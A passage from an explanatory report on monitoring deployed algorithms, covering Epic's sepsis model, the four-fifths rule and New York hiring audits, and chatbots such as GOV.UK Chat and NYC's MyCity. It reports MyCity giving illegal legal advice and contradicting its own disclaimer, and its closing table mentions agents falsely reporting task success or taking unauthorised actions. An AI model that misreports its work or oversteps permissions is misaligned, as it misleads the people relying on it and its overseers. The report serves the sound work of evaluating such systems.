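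Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It trains this version on each hospital's own past patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers chose a decision cutoff for each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

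| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but at least 74% of flagged patients still did not have sepsis. The cutoffs also differed so much that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, probably far fewer. Monitoring thresholds also need to be set for each hospital. If the minimum share of correct alerts had been 20%, Michigan would have been below it from the first day, while Oregon's share could have fallen by almost a quarter without setting off an alarm.

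The results also leave out some difficult cases, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count was not yet available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of suspected infection, so an alert could have helped to make its own prediction count as correct.

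In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues.

### How common change plans and monitoring are

*AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026. Most of the recently authorised devices have no change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17%, and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. A later study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, also found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use the plans. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory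 professionals.

It is hard to tell from these counts how safe the devices are. A manufacturer may have a plan and never check how its device performs in hospitals, or may monitor its device closely without a plan and apply to the FDA for each important change. The final guidance also came out in December 2024, too late for nearly all the devices in the first count.

Surveys of hospitals give more direct evidence about monitoring. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58% of hospitals said they evaluated and monitored their models after introducing them. The share that checked most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 57%. These figures are self-reported, and "monitoring" could mean anything from comparing a model's output with patients'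 outcomes every month to holding a yearly meeting.

Meanwhile, hospitals have much more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Those with at least one use had an average of about nine of the sixteen uses in the survey. The share using generative AI more than doubled in a year, to 77%. Hospitals most often used it to write up notes from recorded consultations, and these notes can't be checked against a later diagnosis the way a sepsis prediction can.

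### Should the hospital or the manufacturer monitor?

The FDA's guidance gives manufacturers the main responsibility for tracking safety and effectiveness as they release updates. Researchers who have studied the Epic model tend to put more of the responsibility on hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients, and the 2021 study of alerts describes health systems as responsible for rapidly assessing and disabling AI alerts. Finlayson and colleagues want hospital committees to do the monitoring together with developers.

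The hospital, like the benefits office, sees the outcomes, and it can turn off an alert the same day. But it may not have the staff to do the checks. Richwine and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their records supplier, so thousands of hospitals could repeat the same checks on the same products. The manufacturer could check each product once for everybody, but it has a commercial reason not to check too thoroughly, as Epic's fact sheet may illustrate.

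Sharing the monitoring work also makes a drop in performance easier to detect. A small hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month and a model that should catch 60% of them would expect 12 catches, but anything from 8 to 16 would be normal chance variation. If the model's sensitivity fell to 50%, the expected number would be 10, and the hospital couldn't detect the change from one month's data. A manufacturer that pooled the month's results from 100 such hospitals would expect 1,200 catches from 2,000 cases. If sensitivity fell to 50% everywhere, it would see about 1,000, far too few to attribute to chance.

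Now suppose the model fails at only one hospital, perhaps because of a new laboratory system, and its sensitivity there falls to 20%. That hospital catches about 4 cases instead of 12 and has good reason to investigate, but the manufacturer's total drops only from 1,200 to 1,192, which looks insignificant. To find the problem, the manufacturer would have to examine each hospital's results separately, and it can do that only if the hospitals record which patients developed sepsis and send it the counts.

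## Hiring tools: the four-fifths rule and published bias audits

Unlike hospitals, which have to set their own limits on false alarms from sepsis models, US employers have had an external threshold since 1978, when four federal agencies issued guidelines on tests and other ways of choosing staff. If a method selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the method disadvantages people of one race, sex or ethnic group. New York City now requires employers to publish the same kind of ratio for AI hiring tools but sets no minimum. The federal government is withdrawing the four-fifths rule.

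### What happens below 0.8

The calculation is a single division:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The guidelines cover any selection procedure, so the rule applies to both typing tests and software that ranks CVs. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, discussed AI tools specifically in *Title VII and AI* (2023).

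When the ratio is below 0.8, the guidelines (EEOC, 2024) normally require the employer to validate the method, for instance by showing that people with high scores do better in the job. The employer should also look for an equally good method with less adverse impact. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't settle whether the employer has broken the law. It therefore works much like a monitoring threshold, and the agencies chose both the value and the response.

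Employers must keep records of their selection rates. If an employer lacks these records and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, can give a department a more favorable result if it hasn't looked for problems.

The agencies look first at the whole hiring process. Suppose an AI tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.70. Interviewers then hire 20% of the remaining men and 27% of the remaining women. Overall, the employer hires 10% of men and about 9.5% of women, a ratio of 0.95, so the agencies would usually leave the AI tool alone. Conversely, three tools used in sequence can each pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.9, yet the whole process fails it with a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

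### Three examples

The last column below shows how often a lottery that ignored group membership would produce a gap at least as large, in either direction.

| First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | Yes | About 5% of the time |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Yes | About 66% of the time |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | No | Practically never |

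In the first example, the ratio is below the four-fifths threshold and chance would seldom produce such a gap, so the rule and the statistics roughly agree.

The second example has the worst ratio but the weakest evidence. If an employer drew ten names at random from these twenty people, the chance of taking exactly five from each group would be

C(10, 5)² / C(20, 10) = 252² / 184,756 ≈ 0.34

Any other split gives a ratio of 0.67 or less. A fair lottery would therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold about two-thirds of the time. Selecting one more person from the second group would raise the ratio to 0.83.

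Large numbers of applicants don't necessarily solve this. If 1,000 people from each group apply and the employer selects 2% of them by lottery, the ratio will still fall below 0.8 more than 40% of the time, because it is calculated from only about 40 selected people. This situation is common because many hiring tools reject nearly everyone.

In the third example, the gap is five percentage points. With so many applicants, it is about seven times the standard error, the usual measure of random variation:

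0.05 / √(0.475 × 0.525 × 2 / 10,000) ≈ 7.1

Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. If the employer had selected the second group at the same rate as the first, it would have selected 500 more people from that group, yet the ratio of 0.90 is well above the four-fifths threshold.

Under the guidelines, a difference too small to fail the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in "both statistical and practical terms". A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. In that case, the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from similar use of the same method elsewhere, much as a manufacturer could pool sepsis results from many hospitals.

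### The federal retreat

The four-fifths figure comes from the guidelines, but the legal principle behind it, disparate impact, is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Under this principle, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII in 1991 without setting a numerical threshold.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then stopped its disparate-impact investigations. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can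 contain "inherent biases".

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Other agencies soon acted on the opinion. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis, another law firm. The Labor Department repealed its own copy, effective 26 October, as part of a larger repeal that Crowell & Moring describe.

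The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers. National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule rescinding it in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule remains in the commission's regulations until a rescission takes effect, but the commission no longer investigates on that basis.

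Employers can still face lawsuits because the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, 2026). A court would still have to decide how large a difference matters, but with less official guidance.

DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported in June that the government had renewed its approval for record-keeping under the guidelines until 2029. The EEOC estimates that the record-keeping covers 887,869 employers and about 1.85 billion job applications a year. But the commission has also proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforce. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that employers may need such data anyway, because some state laws require them and either side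 can use them in court.

### New York's ratio without a pass mark

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.55 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although a rejected candidate might use the figure as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

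For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the people an employer actually selects. Suppose two groups of equal size both have an average score of 50, but the scores spread more widely in the first, with standard deviations of 12 and 10. If both follow a bell curve, half of each group is above the median and the published ratio is 1.0. Now the employer interviews only people who score above 68:

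first group: 6.7% selected

second group: 3.6% selected

impact ratio = 3.6 / 6.7 ≈ 0.54

Nobody has calculated anything wrongly here. The audit simply uses a different decision cutoff from the employer.

An audit may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives a small company more reliable figures, but the combined data could hide a problem that occurs only at that company. Because the audit is annual, a provider could change its model in February while the employer keeps displaying January's ratios until the next audit.

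### Who publishes an audit?

In the best-known study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use automated tools, and the city's rules cover only tools that weigh heavily in the decision. The employer judges whether its tool qualifies and doesn't have to publish its reasoning, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. US federal agencies have similar discretion over the "principal basis" test, but they list many of their AI uses in public inventories.

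Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find. By early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They note that even some auditors who have done this work say the audits don't fully evaluate hiring tools. A ratio doesn't measure, for example, whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handled complaints and reviewed companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential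 non-compliance, while the department had found one.

Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law because a candidate who never receives a notice may not know that a tool was involved. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

Until enforcement improves, an employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation, and they can add up, but only if someone notices the violations. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected candidates evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit.

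### Colorado drops the assessments

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use high-risk AI, and required annual impact assessments. The law never took effect. The state postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*). The AI company xAI challenged the law in court. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

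Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's case could delay it. It covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. A deployer must:

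- tell people that it uses such a tool, for example through a prominent public notice
- explain an adverse decision, and the tool's role in it, within 30 days
- explain how to find out more, including the tool's name and version number
- on request, tell people how to correct wrong personal data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable"
- keep records for three years

The material influence test is broader than the federal "principal basis" test. A score meets the test if it plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome. The law also defines human review quite strictly, since the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not "default to the system output".

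But the deployer doesn't have to test the tool for bias, calculate an impact ratio or set a threshold. The replacement also drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* points out. A rejected applicant in Denver could learn that version 4.2 of a tool ranked her, but not that it selects women at 60% of the rate for men. She could still sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, but she would have to obtain the figures herself.

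The most useful provision for monitoring requires providers to notify deployers of material updates "within a reasonable time", including updates likely to affect the tool's outputs or performance in a way that matters for its intended use. An employer that received such a notice would know when to recalculate its impact ratio, though not whether the ratio had changed. New York's annual audit requirement doesn't include a similar notice.

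The benefits office would probably gain little from any of this. Colorado's law covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and that exclusion may well cover the office's tool.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before any enforcement action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The attorney general must also issue rules on disclosures and human review by 1 January 2027.

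### Is a fixed number worth having?

A large advantage of the four-fifths rule over thresholds that organisations choose for themselves is that someone else sets it, so employers can't change it. Under NIST's framework, an office that exceeds its risk tolerance can raise that tolerance. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can argue that the sample was small or that the test is valid, but it can't lower the threshold to 0.70.

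The rule is also easy to check, because a rejected applicant's lawyer needs only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, not the model or its training data, which the employer may not have. People now use the four-fifths threshold well beyond US hiring. For example, DWP's band for its fraud model, 0.80 to 1.25, is the four-fifths rule applied in both directions (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

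The sample size problem is easier to fix. An agency could keep the 0.8 threshold, require a minimum number of selected people, and add a significance test, which is roughly what the guidelines already allow. Each addition makes the rule more accurate but also gives employers and applicants more to dispute.

Better statistics won't resolve the disagreement between measures of fairness. In the first example, 60 of the 100 people in the first group might be qualified, and 45 of the 100 in the second. A tool that selected exactly the qualified people would make no mistakes, yet its impact ratio would be 0.75. If instead 50 people in each group were qualified, a tool could pick the 50 qualified people from the first group and 50 people at random from the second. Its impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but it would turn away about half of the qualified people in the second group.

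Equal selection rates and equal error rates are different goals, and an employer may be unable to meet both. When selection rates differ, the guidelines let the employer show that its test is valid. They have no comparable answer when selection rates are equal but error rates differ, because a ratio of 1.0 gives the agencies no reason to investigate. In practice, the employer also never learns how the people it rejected would have done, like a bank that turns down borrowers.

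The remaining objection is that employers will adjust their decisions to meet the threshold, a case of Goodhart's law. In the first example, the employer could pass by selecting three more people from the second group (48 / 60 = 0.80) or four fewer from the first (45 / 56 = 0.804). The latter hurts four people without helping anyone. The Justice Department makes a version of this argument, that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intent.

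The pressure is real, but Title VII already forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. An employer can respond lawfully by dropping a requirement that has little to do with the job, which the guidelines encourage. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends disparate-impact law on similar grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), where the question for any screening method is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The ratio doesn't show which response an employer chose, so an agency worried about quotas could ask employers what they changed to get above 0.8.

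New York's published audits raise the same difficulty. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8, even though the city sets no minimum ratio. The tools may be mostly fair, providers may have tuned them to a threshold well known in employment law, or employers with worse ratios may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The researchers found reports from only 18 of 391 employers, so the third explanation is hard to rule out.

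## Public chatbots: measuring a language model with another model

An auditor can measure a hiring tool by counting the applicants it selects, but with a chatbot, someone first has to decide whether each answer is right. Few organisations can pay people to read every conversation, so organisations often use another language model for part of this work. US bank supervisors left generative AI out of their new guidance on models, but the UK government and New York City have both offered generative AI chatbots to the public, with very different results.

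### What changes with free text

Suppose a café owner asks a city's chatbot whether she can keep part of her staff's tips. There are many acceptable answers and many kinds of bad ones, whereas with the fraud tool, the benefits office eventually has only to check whether the claim was fraudulent. The chatbot might state the law correctly but leave out an exception, or link to the right page but summarise it wrongly. The city has to decide which of these flaws count as errors, and the error rate depends heavily on that decision.

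People can also ask a chatbot about anything, so a city might test 500 questions and then receive thousands that nobody thought of. And a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If it gets the tips question wrong one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even a tester who asks five times will miss the fault about a third of the time:

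0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Some errors also matter more than others. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that organisations should govern a general-purpose model by its use. A false summary of a contract may do much more harm than a false summary of a film review. Errors within a single chatbot differ in the same way. A wrong answer about rubbish collection delays someone by a day, but a wrong answer about tips could lead to a lawsuit against the café owner. An overall accuracy figure gives both errors equal weight.

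As with other bought tools, the deployer has to test each update itself, but it can control when updates happen by requesting a dated version of the model. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the version of the chatbot that the government tested in its app in 2025 used a release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dated 14 May 2025. Using a dated release protects against silent updates until the vendor retires it. The chatbot's answers can still change, because the government pages it draws on change every day.

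### How GOV.UK Chat reached the public

GOV.UK Chat searches about 100,000 pages of official guidance for passages relevant to a question, then has a language model write an answer using only those passages. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023 and widened access in stages.

| Stage | Users | What GDS found | What it did next |
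|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, 2023 | 1,000 invited, after a test with a dozen | Nearly 70% found the answers useful, but accuracy was too low | Worked on accuracy, then ran a larger trial |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | Some questions within its scope got no answer | Had the chatbot ask people to clarify ambiguous questions |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 73% found it useful; accuracy reached 90% | Opened it to all users of the GOV.UK app |
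| Quiet launch, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | Performance matched the pilot | Announced it publicly on 14 May |

Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that answers in the first pilot did not reach "the highest level of accuracy" that GOV.UK demands, and that the system had occasionally invented information. GDS still went on to a larger trial, which it announced that November in *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The UK government justified this step in *Government’s experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses* by noting that over two-thirds of earlier users had found the chatbot helpful and that the team had since improved its accuracy.

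According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026), assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers rated inaccurate were correct but incomplete. On this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better underlying models, so a vendor's new model can improve a service as well as damage it.

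The 90% probably counts only the questions that the chatbot answered, and it answered 88% of those within its scope. If so, the share of in-scope questions that get a fully accurate answer is lower:

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79%

A refusal is safer than a wrong answer, but the person still has to look elsewhere.

The usefulness figure is much less certain than the accuracy figure. GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot, so 73% is 33 of them. With so few responses, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The app version may therefore have been no more useful than the 2023 prototype, for which GDS surveyed 157 users.

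Users are also poorly placed to notice errors. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, GDS, 2024) reported that some people thought the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would spot any mistakes. GDS now warns users and links every answer to its sources. The transparency record describes this checking by users as the human review, which is reasonable for a question about a passport photo but less convincing when someone asked the chatbot because they couldn't understand the official page.

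GDS had six criteria for judging each new version, which it describes in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). They cover:

- whether the answer follows the official guidance
- whether it addresses the question
- whether its facts are correct
- whether it leaves out anything necessary
- whether the chatbot performs consistently
- whether it avoids inappropriate content

Each version was meant to improve at least one of these without compromising the others. The FDA asks for something similar when a manufacturer retrains a medical device, but it also asks for a number for the largest acceptable decline. GDS gave no such number, and when it announced the app releases, it didn't state the minimum accuracy for going ahead or the level below which it would switch the chatbot off.

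The quiet launch was a sensible way to compare real use with the pilot before publicising the chatbot. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports "the same level of performance" after more than 15,000 questions, but an outsider can't tell whether a fall to 85% would have stopped the May announcement. By then the app had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), though each has to opt in to use the chatbot.

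### MyCity: a promise of trusted information

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 as a pilot for business owners. The NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised easier access to "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Business owners could reasonably take this promise as a goal, but it includes no metric.

The following March, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot basic questions about the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it told them that businesses could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also told them that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare circumstances.

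City officials disagreed about how many mistakes were acceptable. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, had told a panel that month that government could not lose people's trust "even one time". After the story came out, the mayor's chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the early days of the mapping service MapQuest, which had made mistakes and then improved. No language model can meet Kim's standard of zero mistakes, and Lewis-Martin set no limit. If the city had written down a risk tolerance before launch, it would have had to choose a figure between these two positions.

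The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Fortune (2024) that the case should make cities think about "what problem they are trying to solve".

New York City publishes a yearly list of its algorithms. In the Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), the entry for the MyCity chatbot gives its purpose and records that the city moved it to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. But none of the 14 items that agencies must report is an accuracy figure or a test result, so a café owner couldn't use the list to check whether the new model answered questions about the law on tips correctly.

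#### Three figures from the same summer

The New York City Comptroller, who audits city agencies, later published some of the missing numbers in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025). The technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week, but it had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded. The auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The city's rate also left out answers it had labelled "Room for Improvement", which GDS's assessors would presumably have counted as inaccurate, so New York's 92.7% can't be taken as better than the UK's 90%.

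The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The comptroller calculated that 71% of ratings were negative. The city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 out of 2,200. As the auditors objected, the city's calculation assumes that everyone who left no rating was satisfied. The comptroller's figure covers only the 3% of responses that users rated, and neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong.

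The audit also describes a city policy that requires an average response time under three seconds, with 90% of responses in under five seconds. Named managers must approve the test results before launch. For questions about general city services, the slowest tenth of the chatbot's responses took at least 12 to 16 seconds. The city replied that the limits for complex transactions, 30 and 50 seconds, applied instead. The audit mentions no comparable limit for wrong answers. The evidence of testing before launch was a one-page summary from 2023, which was too short for the auditors to tell whether anyone had checked for inaccurate answers.

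The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, 22 months after the first story about its legal advice. It did so because of a budget gap, not because of any measured value. A member of the new mayor's transition team had read the reporters' stories and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars.

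### What NIST's generative AI profile asks for

NIST published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024, a few months after the MyCity story. It adds suggested actions to the AI Risk Management Framework, some of which are closer to thresholds than anything in the framework's core. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them when deciding whether to launch a system. It also suggests that they set specific criteria for deactivating a system, in line with their risk tolerance, and review those criteria regularly. Either a launch threshold or deactivation criteria would have helped in New York. As usual, NIST leaves organisations to choose the specific values.

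For monitoring after launch, the main actions are under MANAGE 4.1, which myctrl.tools' *Manage 4* lists. NIST suggests that organisations:

- work with outside researchers, industry experts and community representatives
- check whether their own monitoring procedures are effective
- consider sentiment analysis, which estimates from people's words how they feel about the output
- use active learning, in which software picks out the cases most worth a person's attention, to find where the model fails

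Sentiment analysis needs care when a chatbot gives information. A café owner who is wrongly told that she can keep her employees' tips may be delighted. Her sentiment becomes a useful signal only after an employee complains, and by then she is no longer talking to the chatbot. Outside reviewers are more promising, since outsiders found MyCity's errors with a handful of well-chosen questions.

### How a second model grades the first

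The grading model typically receives the user's question, the chatbot's answer and either the source passages or an expert's ideal answer. It splits the chatbot's answer into separate claims and checks each one. The graders for GOV.UK Chat measure factual precision (the share of claims that are right) and factual recall (the share of necessary facts that the answer includes). If an ideal answer contains five facts, and the chatbot states three of them and makes one false claim, precision is 75% (three of four claims) and recall is 60% (three of five facts).

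GDS's published testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, can use Amazon's Nova models to grade answers written by Anthropic's Claude. This seems wise, because models from the same family may miss the same errors. GDS also has a language model check each answer before the user sees it and block any that fail. That check applies a cutoff to each answer, while monitoring uses the share of answers that a grader flags over a week or a month.

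The grader makes mistakes too, so the flagged share isn't the share of bad answers. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. The flags therefore come from two sources:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect screening tests:

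true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 6% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%:

(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 ≈ 3.9%

Now the vendor updates the grading model and its specificity slips to 95%. The chatbot is exactly as good as before. In 10,000 conversations, this happens:

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
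|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 390 | 9,610 | 10,000 |
| Flagged, specificity 97% | 312 | 288 | 600 |
| Flagged, specificity 95% | 312 | 480 | 792 |

The flag rate rises from 6% to 7.9%. If the deployer doesn't know about the slip and still uses 97% in the correction, it estimates the true rate at 6.4% instead of 3.9%. With a monitoring threshold of 5%, it would raise an alarm and might withdraw a chatbot that hadn't changed.

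The opposite error, missing a real increase, is worse. If the true rate of bad answers rises by about a third, from 3.9% to 5.3%, while the grader's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%, the flagged rate stays at 6% and the manager sees no change.

### How far can a deployer trust the grader?

To estimate the two numbers in the correction, the deployer needs people to grade conversations that the model has also graded. Specificity is the harder one to estimate precisely enough. Suppose experts identify 200 good answers and the grader correctly leaves 194 of them unflagged. The estimated specificity is 97%, with a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. Putting the two ends of that range into the formula gives a true rate between 0.8% and 6.8%, which is close to useless for a threshold of 5%. With 2,000 good answers, the range narrows to between 3.0% and 4.8%. A deployer that switches to an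 automatic grader to save on human reviewers may still have to pay for a couple of thousand human judgments first, and for more whenever the grader changes.

Sensitivity poses a different problem because bad answers are rare. Among the 9,400 conversations the grader didn't flag in the example, only 78 are bad, so a reviewer who reads 200 of them can expect to find one or two. A deployer can instead plant errors in test conversations and count how many the grader catches. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

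DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat gives neither figure for its graders, although it does describe structured human evaluation alongside them. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) is a developer's account of testing a chatbot with Ragas, a widely used set of automated metrics. The team often noticed "false negatives", which seem to have been acceptable answers with low scores. They appeared to come from differences in length between the chatbot's answer and the ideal one. This is one team's impression, not a measured error rate, but it suggests that telling a chatbot to write shorter answers could reduce the grader's specificity. The deployer would then see an apparent drop in quality even if the answers were just as good.

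The technology office's weekly report on the MyCity chatbot for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, but the comptroller's team found some by repeating questions. The chatbot first replied that it had no information about business waste, then gave a detailed answer when asked again. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer. A human or machine grader that reads one conversation at a time will probably miss these inconsistencies, because each answer can look acceptable by itself. Someone has to ask the same question several times and compare the answers to find them.

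A deployer can fairly easily separate a change in the chatbot from a change in the grader. It keeps a few hundred old conversations that experts have already graded, and has the grading model mark them again every month. The old answers stay the same, so if the grading model flags more of them, the grader has changed. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, long enough to build such an archive. Never updating both models in the same week also helps. Rao and colleagues list among their open questions how much of this work people should do and how much a model can do.

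### From answers to actions

GDS is also experimenting with agents, which would carry out tasks for people instead of only answering questions. If an agent changed someone's address across several government services, some of its results would be easier to check than a written answer, because evaluators could look for the new address in the records.

| Metric | How to count it | How it can mislead |
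|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Share of tasks that reach the right result in the records | The agent may report success when it has changed the wrong record |
| Human overrides | Share of reviewed actions that staff correct or reverse | The rate falls if staff stop looking carefully |
| Unauthorised actions | Actions outside the agent's written permissions, including blocked attempts | The log misses harmful actions that the permissions allowed |

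Task completion falls quickly as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a task has 20 steps, the agent completes

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

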